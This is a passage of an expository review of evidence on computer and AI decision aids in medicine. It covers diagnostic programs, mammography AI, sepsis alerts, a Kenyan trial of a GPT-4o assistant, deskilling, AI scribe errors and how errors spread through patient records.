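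At four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors into groups to find out what had caused the improvement. Every group used a structured form, which prompted the doctor to ask each patient the same questions. Some groups also had the computer, feedback on their own performance, or both. Doctors with the form alone improved from 45.7 to 56.7 per cent. Those with the form and computer reached 64.8 per cent, and when they also had feedback, every hospital averaged at least 68 per cent. The form therefore accounts for 11 of the 19 points gained with the form and computer, and the computer for about eight. In their statistical analysis, too, the two contributions were about equal.

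Part of the gain may have come from doctors being more willing to commit to a diagnosis. The trial counted a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of patients for whom the first doctor gave none fell from 14 to 2 per cent. That could explain up to 12 of the 20 percentage points in the first row of the table. Definite but wrong diagnoses also became less common, so it doesn't explain the whole gain.

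The program's own diagnosis was right in 68.2 per cent of the 5,739 cases in which doctors or assistants ran it and the final diagnosis was known. In the first Leeds study it was right in 91.8 per cent. The 68.2 per cent figure excludes some patients whose diagnosis seemed obvious to the doctor, but including them raised it only to a little over 70 per cent. A surgeon who based their trust in the program on the Leeds results would have trusted it too much.

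The program did worse still in Scotland. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested it on 6,962 cases at three hospitals and found that its accuracy was between 48 and 59 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the clinicians. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. This conclusion goes too far, because a program that is right less often than the doctor can still help if it is right in some of the cases the doctor gets wrong and the doctor can tell which those are. In a review published the same year, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), Sutton accepts that patients did better after hospitals introduced the program, but attributes much of the improvement to structured data collection and some to feedback. The British trial supports the explanation about data collection, but also suggests that the computer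 added some benefit.

The before-and-after comparisons have two other weaknesses. Doctors may take more care when they know they are being studied, with or without a computer aid. Adams and colleagues allowed for this at four hospitals by staggering the introduction of the different aids, but the other four had only the simple comparison. The standard of correctness may also have shifted. Diagnoses were judged against the diagnosis at discharge, and if a patient had no operation, the doctors who made the discharge diagnosis might already have seen the computer's diagnosis. Perforated appendices are a more reliable measure because the surgeon can see them.

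Doctors approved of the program but often did not run it themselves. Of the 76 who answered a survey after the trial, about 94 per cent thought it should be more widely available. Yet where doctors were encouraged to get the computer's opinion at once, they ran the program themselves in only 44.5 per cent of cases. Research assistants ran it in about 30 per cent more. Hospitals without such assistants would presumably have used it less. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) describes seven health districts in north-west England that tried the system in 1987, only two of which still used it routinely after a year.

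### Mammography from 1998 to 2026

American radiologists widely adopted computer-aided detection for mammograms before anyone had shown that it helped in practice. The software marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at again. The FDA approved the first such system in 1998, and Medicare later paid extra for its use.

Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared results at 43 American centres, seven of which had installed such software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent and biopsies rose by about a fifth, but the number of cancers found did not increase significantly. Lehman and colleagues (2015) examined more recent digital mammograms from over 320,000 women. Radiologists detected 85.3 per cent of cancers with the software and 87.3 per cent without it, and specificity was almost identical. Radiologists in those years therefore lost no measurable accuracy if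 they paid little attention to the software's marks.

The software looked better as a substitute for a second reader. In Britain, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The CADET II trial there (2008) found that one reader with the software detected 198 of 227 cancers, while two readers without it detected 199, although the single reader recalled slightly more women for further tests. American radiologists mostly read alone, so there was no second reading for the software to replace.

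MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, tested a newer program trained on large numbers of mammograms. The program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest, with the program's marks available to them. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without the program. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. False-positive rates were similar, at 1.5 per cent with the program and 1.4 per cent without it.

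Some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the woman, so finding more of them is not necessarily a benefit. The follow-up, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, therefore counted interval cancers, which come to light after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Interval cancers should have been more common in the AI group if the AI had led radiologists to overlook dangerous tumours. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Screening detected 338 of 420 cancers with AI, a sensitivity of 80.5 per cent, and 262 of 355 without it, a sensitivity of 73.8 per cent. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

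The difference in interval cancers alone could be due to chance, but the trial rules out a large increase in them. It is much better evidence about safety than the laboratory readings in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, because the program made its own errors at their natural rate. However, the trial tested one program in one Swedish region, and it does not show whether using the program reduces deaths from breast cancer.

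Radiologists who trusted the older software's marks in 2005 may have felt as confident as those who trust the Swedish program in 2026, but only the later group has a trial, MASAI, to justify that confidence. A radiologist who dismisses the new program because of the old one is mistakenly ignoring that evidence. A hospital that buys a different AI program on the strength of MASAI may again be trusting software without a trial to justify it.

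### Alerts that clinicians override

Prescribing software gives clinicians far more chances to reject advice than mammography software does. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. An override is a mistake only if the alert was right, so these rates alone do not support the common claim that doctors ignore computers.

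Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that American doctors treating outpatients overrode 52.6 per cent of 157,483 alerts. They reviewed a sample of the overrides against the patients' records and judged 53 per cent appropriate. If the sample is typical, doctors overrode about a quarter of all alerts when they should have heeded them.

The proportion of overrides that were appropriate varied widely by type of alert. For allergy alerts it was 92 per cent, often because a patient's record lists as an allergy something the patient tolerates. For alerts about drug doses in patients with poor kidney function, it was 12 per cent. If a hospital ordered its doctors to override fewer alerts, they would heed more kidney warnings but also make more needless drug changes. Removing the poor allergy alerts would be safer, and might also make doctors more willing to read the rest.

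### What sepsis alerts did

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, made the unreliable sepsis model described earlier. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues (2021) measured 0.63 on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Most of the alerts were false, so a nurse who doubted an alert would usually have been right.

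The model also added little to what clinicians already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly. It also missed most of the patients with sepsis, so a doctor who was reassured by the absence of an alert would have been more likely to overlook the condition than one who had switched the model off.

Other sepsis alerts have had better results. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied a program called TREWS at five American hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an adjusted death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest. The adjustment accounted for severity of illness. Prompt responses may explain the difference. But clinicians may also have confirmed alerts fastest on quiet shifts or for patients with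 typical symptoms, who were more likely to survive anyway, and adjustment can only account for recorded differences.

A randomised trial in Saudi Arabia dealt with this problem better. Arabi and colleagues (2024) introduced an alert on 45 hospital wards in random order, so they could compare wards that had the alert with wards still waiting for it. The alert sounded when a patient had at least two of three signs: low blood pressure, fast breathing and altered consciousness. Among about 60,000 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15 per cent lower on wards with the alert. Staff on those wards also measured lactate, a blood marker of severe illness, more often and gave more intravenous fluids.

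This rule is cruder than Epic's model, and any nurse could apply it by hand. Its success suggests that an alert may save lives mainly by making staff examine a patient sooner, even if they do not believe the patient has sepsis. Accuracy still matters, because staff who receive too many false alarms will eventually stop checking.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The best field evidence on language models comes from 16 primary care clinics that the company Penda Health runs in and around Nairobi. Most of their patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a program called AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

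The program sent the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displayed a green signal for no problem, yellow for a minor one or red for a critical one. Officers did not have to ask for this advice, whereas an earlier version, described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, gave feedback only on request. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) tells of an officer, Vyonne Njeri, who thought a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. A yellow box appeared, with advice to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The advice was based on a heart rate she had recorded herself, and she could test it within a minute using a stethoscope.

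Six Kenyan family physicians judged the quality of care from 2,000 sets of notes. The odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult (confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), and the result for treatment plans was similar. However, officers could copy the program's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in what they wrote rather than in what they thought or did. The trial found no clear difference in several measures that are harder to improve by writing better notes, such as whether patients with high blood pressure started treatment.

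The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the program, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. WEMU reports this as a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures, which could mislead readers, since slightly more patients in the AI group had a treatment failure.

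The two results can point in opposite directions because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics with many AI patients, the raw figures would make the program look worse than it was. Adjusting for this is sensible, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment, and that chance could explain, is weak evidence that patients recovered better.

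The trial does not show that the program was useless, either. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 per cent to 1. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The language model cost four cents per patient, so if that estimate is right, each failure prevented would cost about eight dollars in model fees. Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, told the reporters that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Fourteen days of follow-up may also be too short, because a heart defect that an officer missed in a baby with a cold might not become apparent for months.

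The officers' response to red alerts may partly explain why better advice did not clearly lead to better health. The family physicians reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the officer's response justified in only 284 cases.

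Automation bias can account for at most 82 of the other 716 unjustified responses, because only 82 recommendations were neutral or unsafe. At least 634 were responses to advice that the reviewers had endorsed. Under-reliance was therefore a much larger problem than over-reliance, as it was among the pathologists and dermatologists in the laboratory. The reviewers may have been too strict in some cases, since an officer can know without writing it down that a patient cannot afford a test or has already refused it.

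How managers introduce a program can affect these numbers. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the earlier study at Penda, reports 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Sofi's *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* reports that clinicians at first ignored over 35 per cent of critical warnings, and that managers responded by coaching them and tracking ignored alerts. One patient died after a clinician ignored several red alerts. The randomised trial added no incentives or enforcement, so its results apply to officers who are free to disregard the program. The trial cannot show how patients would have done if the officers had acted on more of the 918 sound recommendations.

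### Does using AI weaken unaided skill?

Clinicians who rely appropriately on a good program for months can still lose skill. If the program always finds the growth or flags the abnormal heart rate, they get less practice at noticing these themselves and will do worse when the program is unavailable or wrong. Colonoscopy is convenient for studying this loss because hospitals routinely record the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a bowel growth that can turn into cancer).

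Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The investigators compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

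Loss of skill is one possible cause, but the centres also became busier in the same three months. Their total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including 734 with AI, and busier endoscopists may search less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways that the investigators could not adjust for. Even with AI, the detection rate in the later period was 25.3 per cent, lower than the earlier unaided rate. Either the endoscopists had lost so much skill that the software could not make up for it, or something else had made adenomas harder to find or less common.

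A before-and-after study cannot show which of these explanations is right, because it has no record of what would have happened without the AI. The Leeds study partly addressed this problem because the doctors' results changed back after the program was withdrawn. Researchers in Poland could randomly assign some endoscopists to work without AI for several months, then compare both groups' unaided detection rates. A rise in workload or a change in patients would affect both groups, so a difference between them would be much better evidence that using AI had weakened the endoscopists' skill.

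A Norwegian study published in 2026 found no significant change in unaided detection. The Polish result may therefore not hold everywhere, but the Norwegian study does not prove that doctors keep their skill. A simple comparison needs about 820 examinations in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, and roughly four times as many for a fall half that size. The effect may also depend on how long doctors have used the software and how often they still work without it. Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations, and endoscopists who train with AI from the start may never acquire it.

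## Records and case reports: how an output becomes a fact about the patient

A clinician who follows a wrong alert makes one mistake, but if the clinician also writes the alert's conclusion in the record, colleagues may act on it for years without knowing it came from a computer. An answer the patient once typed can stay in the record just as long. Most trials stop at the first decision, so the evidence on what happens afterwards comes mainly from studies of records.

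### Patients at the keyboard

In 1966 Warner Slack and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin described a computer that took a medical history by questioning the patient directly. The psychiatrist John Greist and colleagues followed in 1973 with a computer interview for predicting suicide risk. In a 1994 review, *An introduction to computer diagnosis in psychiatry*, Morgan and Sireling report that computers had done better than clinicians at predicting further suicide attempts. They suggest that patients may not see a computer as judgemental.

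Some of the best evidence that patients disclose more to a computer comes from an alcohol clinic. In *Psychiatrists and a computer as interrogators of patients with alcohol-related illnesses* (1977), 36 men on their first visit had three interviews, two with psychiatrists and one with a computer. They reported a median intake of 1.19 kg of pure alcohol a week (about 17 bottles of wine) to one of the psychiatrists and 1.58 kg (about 22 bottles) to the computer. Heavy drinkers often understate their drinking, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth, but nobody measured what the men drank. Across the 72 points covered, the psychiatrists and the computer had similar estimated error rates, between 10 and 12 per cent.

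In *Computer aided interviewing in psychiatric social work*, Ferriter (1993) interviewed the parents of psychiatric patients, 10 by computer and 14 in person. Those interviewed by computer gave more extreme answers with fewer factual discrepancies, which Ferriter took as a sign of candour. With groups this small, chance could also explain the difference.

### How the answers compared with clinicians' findings

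*Can a computer take a psychiatric history?* (Carr, Ghosh and Ancill, 1983) compared what patients on a general psychiatric ward told a microcomputer with what the psychiatric team had recorded. Where the two disagreed, the investigators interviewed the patient. They found 90 per cent of the computer's items correct, and the patients considered another 3 per cent correct. Most of the computer histories also contained several items that mattered for the patient's care but were new to the clinicians. 88 per cent of patients found the computer as easy as a clinical interview. The method could not detect a false answer that a patient had given to both the computer and the team, but the study is still good evidence that the computer added to the history.

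Diagnosis was harder for the computer than history-taking. Zetin, Warren and colleagues (1987), in *Computerized Psychiatric Diagnostic Interview*, gave a computer interview to 121 acutely ill inpatients and compared its diagnoses with the hospital's discharge diagnoses for the 100 who finished. They report both a sensitivity and a specificity above 70 per cent only for alcohol and substance abuse. For major depression the sensitivity was above 70 per cent but the specificity apparently was not, and for schizophrenia it was the other way round. The program therefore seems to have diagnosed major depression in at least 30 per cent of the patients who did not have it. The 21 patients who did not finish may have been among the most ill, which would make the program look better than it was.

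Computerized assessment did better with milder illness. In *The development of a computerized assessment for minor psychiatric disorder*, Lewis, Pelosi and colleagues (1988) turned the Clinical Interview Schedule, a standard psychiatric interview, into a program that patients could use by themselves. Its results agreed well with psychiatrists' assessments of how severe symptoms were and who counted as a case. On individual symptoms, its results matched the psychiatrists' about as often as two human interviewers' results match each other. However, Morgan and Sireling wrote six years later that nobody had yet shown that such questionnaires could detect current psychotic symptoms.

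### Why a recorded response can mislead

Suppose a program asks, "Do you hear voices that other people cannot hear?" A woman might misunderstand the purpose of the question and truthfully answer yes, because she hears the neighbours through a thin wall and her deaf husband cannot.

A program that accepts only yes or no causes a different problem, because it has no place for an answer like "once, when I had a fever". The patient has to round the answer to yes or no, and the record will not show that it was rounded.

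Mood can distort answers too. According to Morgan and Sireling, patients whose severe depression had slowed them down scored artificially low on the INTERACT program. A clinician who relied on the score could therefore underestimate the illness in some of the patients who most needed help. Some patients also conceal symptoms. A patient who wants to leave hospital may deny suicidal thoughts to a computer as readily as to a nurse, knowing the nurse will read the answer.

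Finally, a patient can select the wrong answer by accident, and this matters most when the symptom is rare. Suppose that 20 patients in 1,000 hear voices and that one answer in 100 is a slip. About 20 patients will answer yes because they hear voices and about 10 will answer yes by accident, so about a third of the yeses will be false.

### One "yes" on its way through the record

In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman whose husband died six weeks ago goes to her doctor about poor sleep and answers a computer's questions in the waiting room. One question is whether she has heard voices in the past month that other people could not hear. Twice, while falling asleep, she thought she heard her husband call her name. Many bereaved people have such experiences, which are not usually a sign of mental illness. She isn't sure whether she was dreaming, but she has to choose, and she presses yes.

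| Place in the record | Wording | What the reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer, 3 March | "Voices: yes" | Her uncertainty about whether she was dreaming |
| Computer's report | "Reports auditory hallucinations" | The question she was answering |
| Clinic's summary | "Psychotic symptoms" | The source, which was her own answer to a computer |
| Next clinician's note | "History of psychosis" | The date, and with it the link to her husband's death |

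Nobody in this chain has been especially careless. "Auditory hallucinations" is the usual term for voices that others cannot hear, and clinicians count hallucinations among psychotic symptoms. A colleague who reads that the woman had psychotic symptoms last March may naturally write "history of psychosis", a term for an illness that no one diagnosed. If she arrives at an emergency department two years later, confused by an infection, a doctor who reads that note may suspect a relapse and look less hard for the infection.

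Repetition can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose one in 100 patients like her has a psychotic illness, and a yes to this question multiplies the odds by five. Her probability of having one rises to about 5 per cent. A reader who mistakes the report, the summary and the later note for three independent findings would multiply the odds by 125 and reach 56 per cent. All three entries come from one key press, so the odds should be multiplied by five only once.

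### False readings of atrial fibrillation

Investigators have followed real labels in a similar way, using computer readings of electrocardiograms. The machine prints an interpretation, which a physician is supposed to check. Bogun, Anh and colleagues re-examined 2,298 recordings, from 1,085 patients, that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation (*Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, 2004). The label was wrong on 442 of the recordings (19 per cent), from 382 patients.

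The physician who ordered the recording failed to correct the error for 92 of those 382 patients. As a result, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots, and 90 had unnecessary tests. For 43 patients, the false reading led to a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation.

Paroxysmal atrial fibrillation comes and goes, which makes a mistaken diagnosis of it especially hard to remove from a patient's record. A normal recording the following year does not contradict the diagnosis, because the patient may have been between episodes. The only way to discover the mistake may be to find the original recording and reread it.

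Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, carried out a similar study in Swedish primary care. They examined one recording from each of 988 patients whose computer reading mentioned atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related disorder. The reading was wrong for 89 patients. The physician's own interpretation was on file for 77 of them, and 36 of those physicians had accepted the error. They also cite a hospital study by Bae and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison:

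| Study | Setting | Computer readings that were wrong | Wrong readings that the physician did not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues | Hospital | 19% | 24% |
| Bae and colleagues | Hospital | 9% | 15% |
| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care | 9% | 47% |

A likely reason for the higher figure in primary care is that physicians there lack a cardiologist's training. The Swedish physicians consulted a cardiologist in nine cases, and the cardiologist corrected the reading each time. Residents in the laboratory, who also lacked that training, agreed with wrong readings even more often.

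Twelve of the Swedish patients started anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause bleeding, because of the false label. None had a recorded major bleed. Five of the 12 later received a correct diagnosis, either at follow-up or from the regional service that supervises anticoagulant treatment. The investigators mention no correction for the other seven. Lindow and colleagues remark that a diagnosis tends to "stick" to a patient, but both research teams worked retrospectively from records, and neither measured how long a false label lasts.

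### Copied text

Labels spread easily in electronic records because a clinician can paste yesterday's note into today's. Wang, Khanna and Najafi analysed 23,630 hospital progress notes in 2017 and found that clinicians had typed only 18 per cent of the text in a typical note. They had copied 46 per cent and imported the other 36 per cent, such as test results, from elsewhere in the record. Steinkamp and colleagues (2022) examined about 100 million notes from one American health system and found that half of the text duplicated earlier text about the same patient.

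These studies measured repetition, much of which is harmless. A list of past operations, for example, should stay the same from one visit to the next. In 2013, Singh and colleagues came closer to measuring harm. They examined 190 diagnostic errors in primary care, found copied notes in about 7 per cent of cases, and judged that copying had contributed to the error in about a third of those. That is only around five patients, but an investigator can easily miss this cause because a false copied statement looks the same as a true one.

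### Notes that an AI scribe drafts

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft the note, which the clinician checks and signs. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that scribes allow more eye contact with patients and cut the time spent on documentation by about 30 per cent per visit.

The scribe also turned the drug name nebivolol into a Dutch phrase meaning that the patient reported no fun. After another patient described past cancer care, its draft wrongly included advice to continue chemotherapy. Clinicians who judge a draft by whether it looks plausible will notice the first error but are more likely to miss the second, because it reads like ordinary medical advice.

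Investigators have measured error rates in several ways. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 volunteer physicians in California to judge drafts from their own visits. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. They used language models to identify possible errors, ran further language-model checks to try to refute them, and counted only the errors that were not refuted. Pimenta (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, reports a study in which doctors checked summaries sentence by sentence. The work came from Tortus AI, a company with an interest in the result. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that used video as well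 as sound to record simulated medication histories.

| Study | What the investigators counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 draft notes | 11.5% contained invented information, 18% omitted something, 5.3% had an error with a risk of serious harm |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes | 31.3% had at least one verified error |
| Pimenta | 12,999 sentences in notes | 1.47% were invented; 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts were missing from the notes |
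| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes* | 2,160 items of information | 2% were wrong, including a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergy |

The low percentages in the table are not necessarily better results. If 1.47 per cent of sentences contain an invention and the inventions occur independently, 36 per cent of 30-sentence notes will contain at least one. Inventions probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower the share of notes affected.

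The standard of judgement matters even more. Fox and colleagues found that between 28 and 97 per cent of a sample of their notes contained an error, depending on which models reviewed them and how strictly. A physician on the team checked a sample of the errors and judged 20 of the 21 from the final list to be real, but also all nine that had been rejected. "One note in three" therefore reflects one particular standard, and a hospital should not compare it with a vendor's figure obtained in another way.

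Physicians' own notes have errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's comparison that found invented information in 31 per cent of its AI notes and 20 per cent of physicians' notes for the same visits. A hospital should compare AI notes with the notes it has now, including those that tired doctors write from memory in the evening.

### The same losses in a single step

The woman in the invented example acquired a history of psychosis through several people and programs. A scribe can lose the same information in one draft, as these cases from Fox and colleagues' audit illustrate:

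| What happened in the consultation | What the note stated | What was lost |
|---|---|---|
| On the telephone, a clinician remarked that an examination was impossible | A physical examination, with a description of the rash | The source |
| The patient's answer about allergies was inaudible | An aspirin allergy | The uncertainty |
| The clinician planned an electrocardiogram | An electrocardiogram performed that day | The timing |
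| The clinician asked whether an earlier doctor had explained the risks of aspirin | Advice about those risks, given at this visit | The question |

The invented allergy could be dangerous, because the patient had chest pain and aspirin is a standard treatment for a suspected heart attack. A later reader would also have no reason to doubt the examination of the rash, since clinicians normally assume the examination section records what a colleague saw. No real patients took part in these consultations, and the scribes had no access to a medical record, so some errors, such as invented names, would probably be less common in a clinic. If invented names and dates are not counted, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3 to 24.8 per cent.

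Real patients have found similar entries. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* reports cases that the patients' organisation Healthwatch England collected in 2026. In one, a scan showed "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage associated with multiple sclerosis, but the AI tool recorded demyelination. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes a patient who found a false statement about drug use in a medical letter. These cases show that invented entries reach real records, but not how often, because patients report only the errors they notice.

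AI scribes receive little oversight. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 scribes are in use and that none has been regulated as a medical device. In Ontario, the auditor general found that scribes from all 20 approved vendors made at least one error in tests before purchase. The responsible minister replied that these were tests, not patient visits (Futurism, *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*). That is a fair point about the evidence, but about 5,000 doctors in the province were already using scribes.

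A scribe can also copy someone else's mistake into the note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes staged consultations in which an interpreter made 20 errors, ten of them in interpreting what the patient said. Two scribes carried 11 and 12 of the 20 errors into the note, including eight and ten, respectively, of the errors in interpreting the patient. The clinician may have no way to catch such an error, having heard the same wrong translation.

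### How much clinicians correct

Scribe companies and hospitals rely on the clinician to check the draft. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians considered a scribe safe as long as someone checked every note before submission. Taylor and colleagues found that physicians changed a median of 9 per cent of the words, with averages for individual physicians ranging from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent. Of 960 notes, 143 (14.9 per cent) went into the record unedited.

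A physician may leave a note unedited because they have read it and found it correct. Still, the number of errors that entered the record can be roughly estimated. The 31 physicians produced 7,545 drafts in two months. If 5.3 per cent had a potentially serious error, that is about 400 drafts. If such errors were as common in unedited notes as in the rest, about 60 of those drafts would have entered the record unchanged. The real number would be lower if physicians left notes unedited mainly when the notes were correct, and higher if they often corrected the style of a note and missed the error.

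Omissions are especially hard to correct because, as *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out, a clinician can find one only by recalling the consultation. In Fox and colleagues' audit, one scribe repeatedly left out the diagnosis the clinician had given the patient but kept the advice based on it. A busy clinician could agree with everything in such a note and sign it without noticing that the diagnosis was missing.

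Clinicians may also put back some of the uncertainty that a draft has lost. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 62,811 sections of AI drafts with the final versions. Where clinicians replaced text, they added words such as "likely" or "maybe" to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all such words from 3,135.

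This is weaker evidence of added caution than it appears, because the clinicians' replacements were also longer. There were about three hedging words per 100 words both before and after editing. Individual substitutions are stronger evidence. The most common was changing "likely" to "possibly", which clinicians did 71 times, and the reverse was not among the ten most common. Clinicians do sometimes correct a draft that is too sure of a diagnosis, but about 90 per cent of sections had no edit of this kind.

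### When a guess comes back as advice

Clinicians now also give case notes to language models and ask for a diagnosis. If the notes contain a colleague's guess, the model may repeat it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published hospital cases and eight models in 21 configurations. Each model first analysed the case alone, then analysed it again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and instructions to do its own analysis.

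When an expert clinician's list included the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average than they did without the list. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average, though the drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. The misleading lists also contained harmful next steps, and GPT-4o repeated 78 per cent of those that expert raters thought could lead to death.

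The average gain was larger than the average loss, so hiding the clinician's opinion from the model would have a drawback. But some of the gain probably came from the model repeating the answer the expert had supplied.

A model's agreement with a clinician is weaker evidence if the model was given the clinician's diagnosis first. Suppose a model working alone lists the clinician's diagnosis in 80 per cent of cases where the clinician is right and 20 per cent where the clinician is wrong. If the clinician has an even chance of being right, the model's agreement raises that chance to 80 per cent. Now suppose the model is given the clinician's diagnosis first, and lists it in 95 per cent of cases where the clinician is right and 70 per cent where the clinician is wrong. Its agreement then raises the chance only to 58 per cent, although the text on the screen may be identical.

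Lopez and colleagues tested opinions that a clinician had just given, not old entries in a record. But a note reading "history of psychosis" gives a model the same kind of hint, with no sign that it began as one uncertain answer. If the model then lists a psychotic illness and a doctor copies the list into the notes, the record will seem to contain a second opinion supporting the first.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

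The simplest safeguard is to write down where a statement came from. *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts* (Bahamonde, 2026) argues that a note should distinguish between what the clinician observed, inferred and verified, and that an unverified statement is not necessarily false. The bereaved woman's summary could read: "On 3 March answered yes to a computer question about hearing voices; not yet discussed with her." This one line records the question, source, uncertainty and date.

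Bahamonde's article is an opinion piece, but Lopez and colleagues have some experimental evidence for marking uncertainty. When they told three of the models that the clinician was unsure, the models regained the accuracy they had lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of expert lists. Human readers may respond differently, especially if warnings appear on so many entries that readers stop noticing them.

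Keeping the original answer, recording or tracing lets someone check the label later. Bogun and colleagues could find 442 false readings only because the hospital had kept the electrocardiograms. But an original is useful only if someone with the right skill looks at it, and some originals are incomplete. A transcript of only the interpreter's words, for example, does not show what the patient said. Recordings of whole consultations are also much more sensitive than heart tracings, which is a reason not to keep them indefinitely.

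Patients can check many entries, and Carr and colleagues' study is the best evidence that asking them helps. Interviews in that study showed that some disagreements between the computer and the team came from gaps or mistakes in the team's notes. The false entries about demyelination and mushrooms were also discovered because patients read their records. But patients cannot check an electrocardiogram, and someone who concealed a fact from the computer may conceal it again. Open questions are the most useful. "Tell me about the voices" would have brought out the story of the woman's husband, while "You hear voices, is that right?" might have produced another yes.

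Unconfirmed labels could also have an expiry date, which should prompt someone to check them. Penicillin allergy is an encouraging precedent for reviewing old labels, because when allergists test people whose records list the allergy, more than nine in ten usually turn out to tolerate the drug. Deleting expired labels automatically would be dangerous. In Lindow and colleagues' study, 899 of the 988 computer labels were correct, so deleting them all would have removed about ten true diagnoses for every false one.

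The best time for that check may be just before the label leads to treatment. Sweden already refers every patient who starts an anticoagulant to a specialist service, and Lindow and colleagues propose that skilled physicians there reread the original electrocardiogram. This would take far less work than rereading every tracing and would focus on the patients whom a false label is about to put at risk of bleeding.
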